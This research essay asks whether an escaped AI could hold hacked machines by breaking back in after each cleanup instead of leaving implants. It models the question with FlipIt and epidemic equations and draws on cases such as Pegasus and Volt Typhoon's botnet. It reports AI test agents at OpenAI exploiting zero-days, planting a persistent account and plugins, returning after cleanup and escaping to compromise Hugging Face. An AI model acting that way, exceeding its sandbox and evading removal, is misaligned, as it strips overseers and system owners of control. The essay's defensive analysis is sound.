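# Breaking back in after every cleanup: could an AI attacker do without implants?

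## The question and the ideas it rests on

In computer security, persistence means keeping control of a machine after breaking into it. Most intruders who want more than one quick theft need it, because restarts and updates can cut off their access, and somebody eventually notices them and tries to remove them. They usually leave something behind, such as a hidden program, a changed setting or an extra account. Security staff spend much of their effort hunting for these leftovers.

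AI systems can now find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks, sometimes with little human help. An attacker with this ability might leave nothing behind on a hacked computer and simply break in again after each removal. This possibility matters most in scenarios where an AI escapes human control and tries to hold hacked computers while their owners try to take them back. If fast break-ins can replace hidden programs, a defense built around finding those programs becomes much less useful.

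### A server breached twice in two weeks

An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 involved a break-in, its discovery, a cleanup and a return, in that order. The company was testing how well its models could hack. The models ran as agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, in a test environment meant to keep them off the internet. One of the few things they could reach was a server that supplied software packages using JFrog's Artifactory software.

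According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to become administrators of the server on June 26. One agent then created a persistent user account, and over the following days agents installed plugins that let them run commands on the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Late on July 4 the server went down under the load from this activity. The next day responders found the account, the plugins and the changed settings, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By July 6 OpenAI had blocked the vulnerable part of the software and reported the flaw to JFrog.

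OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7. From July 8, agents exploited Artifactory again through a separate flaw, also previously unknown. This time they used the server to reach the public internet, and from there they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, or in how someone has set it up, that lets an outsider do things the owner never allowed. An *exploit* is a working method of using that flaw. A flaw can exist for years before anyone works out how to use it, and it does no harm until then. Both Artifactory flaws were *zero-days*, vulnerabilities for which no fix exists at the time of the attack. Once a flaw is public or the maker has released a fix, it becomes an *n-day* on every machine whose owner has not yet installed the update. A fix from JFrog would therefore end the June flaw only for customers who applied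 it.

The plugins were *implants*, which are code or changed settings that an attacker leaves on a machine to keep control of it. A good implant gives *durable persistence*, which is control that survives a reboot, a patch or a cleanup without a new break-in. The agents' plugins lasted only until responders looked closely. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly review from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, describes BRICKSTORM, a more durable implant that professional intruders place on network equipment, where ordinary security software cannot run. It routinely survives reboots and standard cleanups. Some intruders using it went unnoticed for nearly 400 days, compared with a median of 14 days across Mandiant's investigations in 2025.

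The extra user account is an example of *retained access*, which means stolen passwords, keys and sessions, or added accounts, that still work after the malicious code is gone. What happened on July 8 was *re-entry*, which means regaining access to a system after removal by exploiting the same vulnerability again or a new one. An intruder who logs back in with a stolen password is using retained access, because that requires no second exploit.

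The case doesn't fit the definitions neatly, because the agents only wanted the server for material that would help with their test tasks, and OpenAI itself switched them back on. It had also trained some of the July agents during the weeks when earlier agents were misusing Artifactory, so whatever those models had learned about the server presumably survived its cleanup. But the case still supports the basic point, because the agents were back the day after the restart even though OpenAI had found the implants, removed the agents' credentials and blocked the known hole.

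### What a cleanup takes away

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) writes the instructions that civilian federal agencies follow after a break-in. In CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), responders first work out which machines and accounts the intruder has touched and how the intruder got in. They isolate the affected systems, then remove malicious code, rebuild machines from trusted copies, install patches and reset passwords. Each step takes something different away from the attacker.

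| Step | What the attacker loses | What the attacker may still have |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the affected machines | Secrecy | Machines that the search missed |
| Removing malicious code | The implants that responders found | Implants that they did not find |
| Patching | The exploit for that flaw, on those machines | Exploits for other flaws, and the same exploit against anyone who has not patched |
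| Resetting credentials and deleting added accounts | Retained access | Passwords and keys that nobody knew were stolen |
| Rebuilding from clean copies | Nearly everything still hidden in the software | Implants in the hardware, and every undiscovered flaw in the clean copy |

The last cell is easy to overlook. A rebuilt server runs the same product as before, so it still has all the vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet.

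Fully evicting an intruder is hard work. CISA warns that intruders often have several ways of staying and can return to cleaned areas if the eradication is careless, so it tells responders to account for all of those ways before removing any, and to avoid alerting the intruder early. After the SolarWinds campaign, which the US government attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service, Goldstein (2021) conceded in *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats* that some organizations would find the full procedure time-consuming or need outside help with it. Some of the planning has since become more systematic. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) describes software that uses a database of countermeasures to assemble a plan for the techniques the intruder has used.

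Hugging Face went through the same steps in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed their foothold, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other secrets, a sensible precaution when nobody can be certain what an intruder has copied. For the search, the company used its own AI analysis agents, which went through more than 17,000 recorded events and did in hours what would usually take days.

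Most of this effort goes into removing an attacker's ways of staying, so it does much less against one that relies on re-entry alone. Rebuilding a machine ends the current intrusion, but the attacker needs neither an implant nor a stolen password to get back in. Patching does hinder such an attacker, but only for flaws that someone on the defending side knows about. The CISA manual instructs responders to keep watching for re-entry after eradication, and to return to containment and analysis if they see new activity. That loop presumably ends after a round or two for most intruders, but it might not end with a fast AI attacker.

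### Why takeover scenarios need an answer to cleanup

In one family of takeover scenarios, an AI escapes from its developer, copies itself onto outside computers and uses hacking to gain more computing power, money or control over infrastructure. This takes time, during which the owners of the hacked machines are working through something like the list above. A scenario in which an AI seizes a million servers in a day therefore also needs an explanation of how the AI still controls them a month later.

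The common answers are concealment and redundancy. An AI could keep dormant copies that wake up when the active ones go down, scatter copies over many countries, or bury components in systems that nobody dares to switch off. Occasionally someone suggests that an AI could treat hacked accounts as disposable and keep acquiring new ones as the old ones disappear. That is close to re-entry, but it usually appears as one tactic among many, with no explanation of where the new break-ins would come from or how long each would last.

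METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, has studied how close real systems are to surviving on their own. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the most capable internal models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared with it. The report defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that the agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant size from an active investigation by the company. Both judgments are based on models from February and March 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

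They also don't specify what makes a deployment robust. It could be that nobody finds it, that it has spare copies, or that it breaks back in, and these call for different defenses. Better detection helps a great deal against a hidden implant but less against an attacker that expects detection and has another exploit ready.

A 2025 paper by Vermeer, of the policy institute RAND, explores three ways the United States could counter a rogue AI that has already spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI tools deployed against it. The paper considers only options that have global reach and that the country could in theory carry out alone and at short notice. The first two are extreme measures that anyone would probably consider only if cleaning up machine by machine had failed or was too slow. Cleanup might fail, for example,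 if the attacker can retake cleaned machines.

Slow decisions are another. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* notes that there are no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. At OpenAI, for example, eight days passed between the first alert about the package server and the start of its cleanup. The delays would probably be longer across borders. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants, playing the senior committee of the US National Security Council, faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to establish who was behind the attack in order to shape the international response.

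### Two versions of the claim

The idea that an AI could do without implants comes in two strengths, and people can easily slide from one to the other.

The strong form of the claim is that an AI that can make exploits quickly doesn't need implants on any target. However well the owner maintains a system, an AI that loses access will regain it soon enough that the interruption makes little difference. On this view, attackers use implants out of habit, from a time when exploits were scarce and slow to make.

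The weak form says that this holds only for a large pool of *interchangeable targets*, systems that any similar system could replace for the attacker's purposes. An AI that needs computing power can use almost any servers. If it loses a hundred machines to cleanups and takes a hundred others the same day, it is no worse off, even if it never regains the original hundred. *Particular targets* are systems that nothing else can replace, such as one bank's payment system or one ministry's mail server. Volexity (2020) investigated three break-ins by the same group at a single think tank. The group wanted the email of specific people there, so another organization's server would not have met its needs.

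An experiment by Palisade Research suggests how the weak form might look under ideal conditions for the attacker. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Palisade had AI agents break into test computers and install copies of themselves, then built a simulator that chains such copies together at the measured speeds and success rates. In twelve simulated hours, Anthropic's model Opus produced 13,000 copies. But the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, the test computers had weak defenses, and the researchers had told the agents which machines to attack. The researchers call the result an upper limit. It provides no information about particular targets, because the simulator treats all machines as interchangeable.

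Both forms depend on three conditions: a new way in must exist, the attacker must be able to use it before somebody closes it, and the attacker must survive somewhere to use it.

Making exploits quickly helps mostly with the timing. It doesn't help if the software has no flaws left, but the attacker doesn't need a newly discovered flaw. An n-day works on any machine whose owner is late in installing the update. The strong form of the claim requires the conditions to hold on one given system after every cleanup, against an owner who now knows about the attacker. The weak form requires them to hold only often enough across the pool, since the attacker can skip the machines where they don't.

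The condition most easily overlooked in discussions of fast hacking is that the attacker must survive the cleanup. In July 2026 the agents did not have to arrange their own survival, because the cleanup covered the package server but not the computers running the models, and OpenAI then restarted the agents. If the company had kept the tests switched off, the second flaw in Artifactory would still have been there on July 8, but none of those agents would have been running to exploit it. An AI on the run could not count on a developer to restart it. It would need a *surviving base*, meaning machines outside the cleaned set from which to launch the next break-in, and the owners of those machines can run a cleanup too.

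## How much control repeated break-ins give: three simple models

An attacker that relies on re-entry alternates between holding a machine and being shut out of it. Three simple models give an idea of how much control this leaves: a formula for one machine, a game between attacker and defender in which every move uses up resources, and an equation from epidemiology for a whole population of machines. None of them can forecast a real contest, but they show which quantities matter and where faster exploits would change the outcome.

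### One machine, lost and retaken

The *hold time* is how long the attacker keeps a machine before losing it, and the *gap time* is how long it then takes to get the machine back. If H is the average hold time and G the average gap time, a full cycle lasts H + G on average. Over many cycles the attacker controls the machine for this share of the time:

H / (H + G)

Only the averages matter here, so a few very long holds can make up for many short ones. Because measured hold times vary widely, the figures below are only examples.

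| Average hold | Average gap | Share of time in control | Break-ins per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 days | 22 days | 44% | 9 |
| 17 days | 1 day | 94% | 20 |
| 17 days | 4 hours | 99% | 21 |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | 50% | about 1,100 |

Cutting the gap from 22 days to one day more than doubles the share of time the attacker controls the machine. Cutting it further to four hours adds only five percentage points, because the attacker already has control nearly all the time. So if owners take weeks to notice a break-in, an attacker that needs four hours to return is hardly better off than one that needs a day.

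In the last row, the owner notices quickly, so the attacker has the machine only half the time despite being as fast as before. To hold a machine 90% of the time, an attacker has to get back in within a ninth of the time each hold lasts. That is almost two days when holds last 17 days, and 27 minutes when they last four hours. The attacker in the last row also has to break in about 50 times as often as in the row above, each time using a flaw that still works.

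Equal shares are not always equally useful. Suppose the attacker needs an hour after each break-in to set up its tools again. With four-hour holds and gaps, this cuts the useful share from 50% to 38%, but with 17-day holds it makes little difference. A long computation that has to run without interruption might be impossible with four-hour holds. An attacker that wants to copy one mailbox may need only a single hold, in which case its long-run share doesn't matter.

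### When a return can fail

The formula takes for granted that the attacker always gets back in. Suppose instead that each return succeeds with probability p, and that a single failure shuts the attacker out for good. The expected number of holding periods, including the first, is

1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p)

For p = 0.9, this comes to 10 holds. With 17-day holds, the attacker can expect 170 days of control in total before it loses access for good. Its share of time in control therefore approaches zero over the very long run, however short the gaps between holds were.

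A constant p overstates the attacker's chances, since defenders usually learn something from each incident. If p starts at 0.9 and falls by a fifth with every cycle, the chances of each return succeeding are 0.9, 0.72, 0.58, 0.46 and so on. The expected number of holding periods is 1 + 0.9 + (0.9 × 0.72) + (0.9 × 0.72 × 0.58) + …, or about 3.2, which gives 54 days of control instead of 170. The chance of returning five times in a row drops from 59% to 6%.

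These results depend heavily on the assumption that a failure is final. If the attacker can try again, a failed attempt only lengthens the gap. For example, if each attempt takes four hours and has a 10% chance of success, the average gap is 40 hours, and with 17-day holds the attacker still controls the machine 91% of the time. Defenders therefore gain much more from making failures permanent than from making single attempts unreliable. An attacker can keep trying only while it has other flaws to try and somewhere safe to try them from.

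### FlipIt: a contest in which every move has a price

So far the hold and gap times have been given in advance, but in practice both sides influence them by choosing how often to act. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, such as a computer or a password. Either player can take control at any moment by making a move, but each move takes money or effort. The attacker's move is a break-in, and the defender's is a reset, such as reinstalling the software or changing the password. Moves are secret, so a player learns who had control only by making a move, and sometimes wastes a move retaking what it already had.

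Each player's payoff is the share of time it controls the resource, minus the average cost of its moves per day. Cost is naturally measured in days of control, so a break-in with a cost of 10 cancels out the value of ten days of control to the attacker.

In the simplest version, both sides move at regular intervals, each starting at a random moment. Let the attacker break in *a* times a day at a cost of *k* each, and let the defender reset *d* times a day at a cost of *c* each. If the defender moves more often, resets are 1/d days apart, and the attacker breaks in during a fraction a/d of the intervals between them, at a random point. When it does, it keeps the machine for half the interval on average, so it controls the machine a/(2d) of the time. If the attacker moves more often, the same reasoning applies with the roles swapped.

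| | Attacker's share | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender moves at least as often | a/(2d) | a/(2d) − ka | 1 − a/(2d) − cd |
| Attacker moves at least as often | 1 − d/(2a) | 1 − d/(2a) − ka | d/(2a) − cd |

The defender can make the attacker give up by resetting often enough. A break-in gives the attacker control for at most half an interval on average, or 1/(2d) days. If that is less than the cost k, the attacker's best choice is not to play, so the defender needs to reset at a rate above 1/(2k). If a break-in costs the equivalent of 10 days of control, resetting more often than every 20 days is enough. If better tools reduce the cost to half a day, the defender needs more than one reset a day.

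An attacker that can tell when a reset has happened is harder to drive out. It breaks back in immediately and keeps the machine for the whole interval instead of half of it, so the defender has to reset twice as often, at a rate above 1/k. The attacker doesn't need to know the schedule in advance. *QFlip* (Oakley and Oprea, 2019) describes a player that starts with no information about its opponent and learns by trial and error. The paper proves that against an opponent with regular intervals, this player ends up moving right after each of the opponent's moves. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest random reset times as a remedy, because knowing when the last reset happened then doesn't help predict the next. But in their game the attacker can only learn about a reset by making a move, which lowers its score. An attacker that is using the machine all the time would notice the loss without making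 a move, so random timing wouldn't help the defender much.

The side whose moves cost less has a large advantage. Van Dijk and colleagues worked out the equilibrium, the pair of move rates at which neither side gains by changing its own. If a reset costs a tenth as much as a break-in, the attacker has control 5% of the time, and if the costs are reversed, 95%. In both cases the side with the more expensive moves gets a payoff of zero, because its moves cost as much as its control is worth.

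The attacker's control can also change abruptly. Suppose the defender commits to a reset rate, and the attacker knows it and responds as well as it can. As long as a break-in costs more than about 54% of what a reset costs, the defender does best by resetting just fast enough to drive the attacker out. Below that threshold, driving the attacker out is no longer worth the expense, so the defender does best by resetting only occasionally, which leaves the attacker in control more than 86% of the time. A modest fall in the cost of break-ins near this threshold could therefore take an attacker from no control to nearly complete control. Making resets cheaper has the opposite effect, which is why the paper recommends virtual machines, simulated computers that an owner can quickly rebuild from a clean copy.

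An insider changes the point at which the defender gives up. *BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) adds a person inside the organization who steals or leaks part of the resource's value without changing who controls it. The reset rate that drives out an attacker acting alone stays the same, but the defender has less reason to keep resetting that often. If the insider takes half the value, the defender gives up while break-ins still cost twice as much as the 54% figure implies.

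FlipIt gives less assurance that a defender can drive an attacker out when the attacker needs one particular system than when any server will do. The cost k depends on how much the attacker values control, so the same exploit has a lower k against a more important target. An AI that can use any server will move on when retaking one takes too much effort. An AI that needs one particular system to survive might put almost any amount of effort into retaking it, and the defender would then have to reset it extremely often.

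### Break-ins that take time, and several machines at once

In FlipIt, each break-in reduces the attacker's payoff but takes no time. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (Zhang, Zheng and Shroff, 2015) instead models an attacker that sees every reset and needs a certain time to get back in. If resets follow a regular schedule, the attacker's best response is either to attack immediately after a reset or to leave the machine alone until the next one.

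If a break-in always takes four hours, a reset every four hours shuts the attacker out completely, because each reset comes just as the attack would succeed. With one reset a day, the attacker spends four hours getting in and holds the machine for the other 20, or 83% of the time. This is the share-of-time formula again, with H = 20 and G = 4, except that on a fixed schedule, each hour the attacker saves on the break-in also adds an hour to the hold.

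Each reset therefore keeps a machine clean for exactly as long as a break-in takes. This matters when the defender has many machines and can do only a limited number of resets, the situation that mainly interests Zhang and colleagues. Keeping 1,000 machines clean all the time against four-hour break-ins takes 6,000 resets a day. A defender who can manage only 600 gets the equivalent of 100 clean machines, however it spreads the resets, and would do best to use them on the machines where control matters most. If break-ins become ten times faster, the same 600 resets provide the equivalent of only 10 clean machines.

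The number of machines the attacker needs at the same time also matters. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues) compares an attacker that must control all of several resources with an attacker that needs only one of them. If an attacker holds each of ten machines 20% of the time, and both sides act at random moments and independently on each machine, it holds all ten at once about one ten-millionth of the time and at least one of them 89% of the time.

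An attacker that needs only a surviving base is in this second position. It can do badly on every machine and still usually have somewhere to work from. If the defender resets all ten machines together, as often as it reset each one before, the attacker has at least one machine 71% of the time instead of 89%. This fits CISA's advice to find all of an intruder's ways of staying before removing any of them. But 71% is still high, and the calculation assumes that the attacker can launch break-ins even when it holds none of the ten.

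All these versions leave out the fact that a real cleanup usually also closes a way in. In the basic game, a reset returns the machine to the defender in the same condition as before, and the next break-in takes the same effort and is certain to work. Van Dijk and colleagues sketch a refinement in which the attacker chooses between a published exploit and a more expensive zero-day, and the defender chooses between patching and a full reinstallation. Only a reinstallation recovers a machine from an attacker that used a zero-day. But the zero-day still works every time, as if the attacker had an endless supply.

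They also mention moves that can fail and costs that change over time, and either could represent a defender who fixes things. If a break-in costs half a day of control at first, and each cleanup raises that cost by a quarter, the cost after ten cleanups is about 4.7 days. The defender, who at first needed more than one reset a day to drive the attacker out, then needs only about one every nine days. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (Banik, Bopardikar and Hovakimyan, 2024) lists one extension by other researchers in which the players' actions depend on which exploitable vulnerability is available. That seems closer to the real problem than most of the FlipIt literature, where the players usually compete only over timing and cost.

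### A population of machines

An attacker that spreads from machine to machine behaves somewhat like an infection, and researchers have modeled computer viruses this way since the early 1990s. In the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, a machine is either free or in the attacker's hands, and a cleaned machine can fall again right away. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, give the standard equation, which comes from Kephart and White. With slightly different symbols it reads:

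dI/dt = b × I × (1 − I/N) − I/D

The attacker holds I of the N machines. Each held machine captures b others per day while nearly all the others are free, and defenders clean it after D days on average. The factor (1 − I/N) is the fraction of machines still free. The spread slows as this fraction falls, because attempts against machines the attacker already holds are wasted.

The two terms balance when the attacker holds a share of 1 − 1/(bD) of all machines. The product bD is the number of captures one held machine makes before its cleanup, if most of the others are free. If each held machine makes 0.5 captures a day and is cleaned up after 10 days, bD is 5 and the attacker ends up with 80% of the machines. If cleanup comes after one day, bD is only 0.5, so new captures don't replace the machines lost to cleanup and the outbreak ends. The number of held machines would halve about every 1.4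 days, and an attacker with 1,000 of them would be down to one in about two weeks.

The dividing line, bD = 1, is the *epidemic threshold*, which in this example is a cleanup time of two days. The attacker's share changes quickly near it. Cleanup after four days leaves the attacker with 50% of the machines, and cleanup after two and a half days leaves 20%. An improvement in cleanup speed that looks small on a single machine can therefore decide the outcome for the whole population.

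The one-machine formula has no such threshold. With a hold of one day and a gap of two and a half days, the attacker holds the machine 29% of the time and can continue indefinitely. The epidemic equation differs because its break-ins start from machines the attacker holds, so cleanups also reduce its ability to attack. At the 80% level, a cleaned machine stays free for two and a half days on average, and this gap gets longer when the attacker has fewer machines to attack from. An AI with a safe base elsewhere could keep the gap at two and a half days however many other machines it lost, so fast cleanup would shrink its share without ending the outbreak.

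The equation leaves out chance. In *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics*, Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley treated captures and cleanups as random events among a limited number of machines. In their model every outbreak eventually ends, because at some point defenders happen to clean the last captured machine before it captures another. Below the threshold, the expected time until this happens grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines. Well above the threshold, it grows so steeply with the number of machines that an outbreak in a large network is effectively permanent.

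The threshold also depends on how the machines are connected. The simple equation treats all machines as about equally connected. Chakrabarti and colleagues found that for a network of any shape, the threshold depends on the largest eigenvalue of its adjacency matrix, the table that records which machines can reach each other. This eigenvalue rises when a few machines have very many connections. In a network with one central server linked to 10,000 other machines, each machine has about two connections on average, but the eigenvalue is 100. An outbreak can last at capture rates far below the threshold calculated from the average, because the central server keeps reinfecting the rest. Cleaning and protecting such machines first should therefore help more than treating all machines alike.

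Some of the other simplifications favor the defender. At the 80% level, four out of five break-in attempts hit machines that the attacker already has. An AI that kept track of its own machines would aim only at free ones, and it could hold nearly every machine. But the threshold would stay about the same, because almost every machine is free while an outbreak is small. The equation also assumes unlimited staff for the defenders. If the attacker holds 800,000 out of a million machines, cleaning each one after 10 days means 80,000 cleanups a day. Cutting that time to below the two-day threshold would take more than 400,000 cleanups a day at first, compared with 500 a day if the defenders start against the same attack when it has reached only 1,000 machines.

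The model is also of little use for particular targets. It gives every machine the same risk, so "80% held" means that the attacker controls each machine 80% of the time. Real owners differ widely, and the same total could come from many neglected servers that the attacker never loses and fewer well-run ones that it never gets.

The largest simplification is again that a cleaned machine is as vulnerable as before. The opposite assumption, that cleanup fixes the vulnerability for good, gives the susceptible-infected-removed model. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* studies this case and finds a similar threshold, but here it determines how many machines the attacker captures in total, because the outbreak always ends. With 0.5 captures a day and cleanup after 10 days, the attacker would capture about 99% of the machines at some point, but each only once. After the peak, the number it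 still held would halve about every week until none were left, whereas the same rates gave it 80% of all machines permanently when cleaned machines stayed vulnerable.

Reality presumably lies between the two. A cleanup closes one way in, and the machine is safe until the attacker finds another that works on it. If this takes S days on average, the attacker's long-run share becomes

(1 − 1/(bD)) × D/(D + S)

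With the same rates as before, if the attacker takes one day to find a new way in, it holds 73% of the machines, close to the original 80%. If it takes 30 days, it holds 20%, and if it takes 90 days, 8%. So making new exploits quickly helps the attacker a great deal in this version, as long as there are flaws left to exploit. But the threshold is unchanged. If defenders clean each machine before the attacker has used it to capture another, the outbreak ends however quickly new exploits arrive, unless those exploits also let each machine capture others faster.

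## Attackers that already return instead of staying

Some human attackers already do without durable implants on most of the devices they control. Their malicious code runs only in memory, so a restart erases it, and they reinfect the device if they still want it. Researchers have documented five such operations in some detail. One spied on corporate networks, two infected phones, and two each took over thousands of home and office devices. The attackers had different reasons for accepting the losses, and they didn't all regain access in the same way.

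### Duqu 2.0: reinfected by the neighbors

Early in 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered intruders in its own network. They had started with an employee in one of its smaller Asia-Pacific offices and had used as many as three zero-days. Kaspersky's *The Duqu 2.0* (2015) describes their malware, which ran almost entirely in memory. The attackers infected servers that seldom restart and used them to reinfect other computers soon after a restart had cleared the malware, with no new attack from outside. The domain controller, the server that manages accounts and permissions for a Windows network, also sent a small backdoor to the other computers at regular intervals.

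Kaspersky thinks the attackers did this mainly for stealth. Security products look for unusual files on a disk, and investigators can copy a disk and study it for as long as they like. Malware in memory is harder to study because investigators have to capture it while it is running.

The attackers had planned for the obvious weak point, a power failure that restarted every machine at once. On a few computers with a direct internet connection, they installed drivers, low-level software that let them get back into the internal network. They could then log in with stolen passwords and reinstall everything.

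This makes Duqu 2.0 a weaker precedent than it first seems. Once the attackers had administrator rights, they needed no exploit to retake a computer, so most of these returns weren't re-entry in the strict sense. They depended on retained access, other infected computers on the network and a handful of implants. Because the attackers didn't need an implant on *every* machine, defenders gain very little by cleaning such a network one computer at a time.

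The attackers had probably been inside since before November 2014, when Microsoft fixed one of the flaws they seem to have used. Kaspersky discovered them during a security sweep.

### Phones infected again and again

Attackers who target iPhones may have little choice but to break in again, because Apple's operating system makes it hard for outside code to survive a restart. Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, could survive one in 2016. According to Amnesty International's *Forensic Methodology Report* (2021), that version used the same flaw to get into the phone and to start up again after a reboot. In later cases, Pegasus customers infected the same phones repeatedly.

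The best-documented example comes from El Salvador. Citizen Lab's *Project Torogoz* (2022) confirmed infections on 37 phones belonging to 35 journalists and activists between July 2020 and November 2021. Nieman Lab's *35 journalists and activists in El Salvador were spied on* (2022) gives a total of 226 infections, about six per phone. Scoop's *Pegasus Attacks In El Salvador*, which carries a statement by the digital rights group Access Now, mentions one device that the operators reinfected more than 40 times. If they spread these infections evenly over the whole period, they reinfected the device about every 13 days.

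Restarts probably don't account for all of the repeat infections. NSO's customers pay for a limited number of simultaneous infections. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab told El Faro, the news site where most of the victims worked, that a license in use on one person's phone can't be used on other people at the same time. The operators may have stopped spying on one journalist to spy on another, then returned to the first. Either way, they treated a new infection as routine, and an attacker who can do that loses little when a phone restarts.

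Reinfection was routine because the exploits were reliable and required no action from the victim. Citizen Lab found traces of at least two of these *zero-click* exploits. The operators used the first, KISMET, between July and December 2020. The second, FORCEDENTRY, probably accounts for most of the iPhone infections between February and November 2021. Citizen Lab's *Independent Peer Review of Amnesty International’s Forensic Methods for Identifying Pegasus Spyware* (2021) judged that the newer exploit worked quite differently from KISMET, so NSO had apparently replaced the old exploit instead of repairing it. When an operator later tried FORCEDENTRY on a journalist's phone that had Apple's fix, the attack failed.

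Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus*, an analysis from July 2026, draws on internal NSO documents disclosed in a lawsuit by WhatsApp. The documents and earlier forensic work point to five zero-click exploits for iPhones between 2018 and 2021. Apple probably disabled one of them by accident in 2019, while responding to Google's research on similar flaws. Any software update could break an exploit, so NSO had to keep working on the product for its customers to be able to break back into phones.

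The documents also suggest that NSO limited how many times customers could target the same person and made them wait between attempts, because an attempt can leave traces even if it fails. So the gaps between infections were partly deliberate. An AI that developed exploits much faster would have the same reason to wait if it wanted to keep them secret. Between infections, Pegasus customers might still have been able to get into the victim's online accounts with passwords and login tokens taken from the phone.

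In 2023 Kaspersky found that it had been hacked again, this time through its employees' iPhones. In its first report, Kaspersky (2023) named the campaign Operation Triangulation, traced the oldest infections to 2019 and found the attack still going on in June 2023. The attackers sent an invisible message whose attachment started a chain of exploits without any action by the user. The resulting implant ran only in memory, most likely because of the limits of Apple's system, so after a restart the attackers had to send another message and run the whole chain again. If nobody restarted the phone, the implant Kaspersky analyzed would delete itself after 30 days unless the attackers extended that period.

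The attackers did leave behind an altered settings file, which stopped the phone from installing updates. This gave them no control over the phone after a restart, but it kept the flaws open for the next infection. Such a change counts as an implant, so even this operation didn't rely purely on re-entry. Kaspersky advised victims to reset the phone completely and update it immediately.

The attackers eventually lost their exploits because they had to reinfect phones. Kaspersky's researchers couldn't extract the malware from the phones, so they routed the traffic of previously infected phones through their own server and waited. Kaspersky reports that the first reinfection they recorded gave them a small program that checked the phone before the real attack. A later one yielded two exploits and a clue to the type of attachment used. Over several months, the researchers collected the attachment,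 the implant and its extra modules, and reported four zero-days to Apple. With a durable implant, the attackers could have sent their exploits once, before anyone was monitoring the phones' traffic.

The fixes in 2023 stopped one set of exploits, but someone kept the ability to build more. In March 2026, Kaspersky (2026) analyzed Coruna, a set of iPhone exploits that attackers now use indiscriminately, and concluded that it was an updated version of the Triangulation framework. Two of its exploits for the core of the operating system date from after the 2023 disclosure. Apple has since fixed the flaws they used.

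### Raptor Train: too many devices to miss any one

Raptor Train was a *botnet*, a network of hacked devices under common control. Black Lotus Labs, the research team at the telecom company Lumen, traced it back to May 2020. The attackers, probably a Chinese state group known as Flax Typhoon, took over routers, cameras, video recorders and storage devices. At the peak in June 2023, they controlled more than 60,000 at once.

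The operators kept each device for only about 17 days on average. Every sample of the main implant that Black Lotus Labs found ran in memory, and most of the implants could not survive a restart. The researchers concluded that the operators didn't mind the turnover, because there were so many other vulnerable devices on the internet. The operators were probably exploiting more than 20 types of device, using both zero-days and n-days.

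The operators of a network like this must keep capturing devices. In August 2024 it had about 30,000 devices on average, and if each stayed in the network for 17 days, the operators had to capture nearly 1,800 a day to maintain that number. At that rate, they would have made about 750,000 captures in the 14 months since the peak. Black Lotus Labs counted somewhat more than 200,000 different devices. These averages are too rough for an exact comparison, but the operators presumably captured many devices several times, since a restart clears the malware but leaves the flaw in place.

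Raptor Train differed from the epidemic model in that its operators attacked mainly from rented servers, not from the captured devices. Losing devices therefore hardly reduced their ability to capture more. The servers lasted about 77 days on average. The operators used at most five to control the botnet between 2020 and 2022, and as many as 60 in the summer of 2024.

The FBI then targeted this layer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*, agents with a court order took over the operators' infrastructure and used it to send commands that disabled the malware on infected devices. Someone tried to stop the operation by flooding the FBI's systems with traffic, but failed. Over four years, the operators had lost far more devices to random restarts than they could have lost to any single cleanup,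 but the restarts had never affected the servers.

### KV-botnet: a cleanup the attackers tried to reverse

The KV-botnet comes closest to a real test of re-entry. Volt Typhoon, another Chinese state group, used it to hide the origin of its attacks on US critical infrastructure. The botnet consisted of several clusters of small-office routers, firewalls and cameras. The main KV cluster carried the group's covert traffic, and the JDY cluster scanned the internet for targets.

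The malware in the KV cluster ran only in memory. Black Lotus Labs' *KV-botnet* points out that switching a device off and on removed it, after which the operators had to exploit the device again. They could count on the flaws still being there because most of the routers were too old to get security updates from their makers.

In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted the malware from hundreds of routers in the United States and blocked their contact with the botnet. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* says this protection was temporary. Restarting a router had previously removed the malware, but after the operation it also undid the FBI's protection and left the router open to reinfection.

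Lumen could watch the response, because part of the traffic crossed its network.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 29–30, 2023 | The operators attack about 270 cameras |
| December 5 | A backup control server makes its first contact with a hacked device; the operators attack about 170 NetGear firewalls |
| December 6 | A court issues the first FBI warrant |
| December 8 | The operators attack devices for eight hours without a break |
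| December 9 | They continue for nearly ten hours |
| December 11 | They attack for another hour, and a new server for delivering malware appears |
| December 12–13 | Lumen blocks the known servers and publishes its findings |
| January 3, 2024 | Lumen sees the last contact between a hacked device and the backup server |
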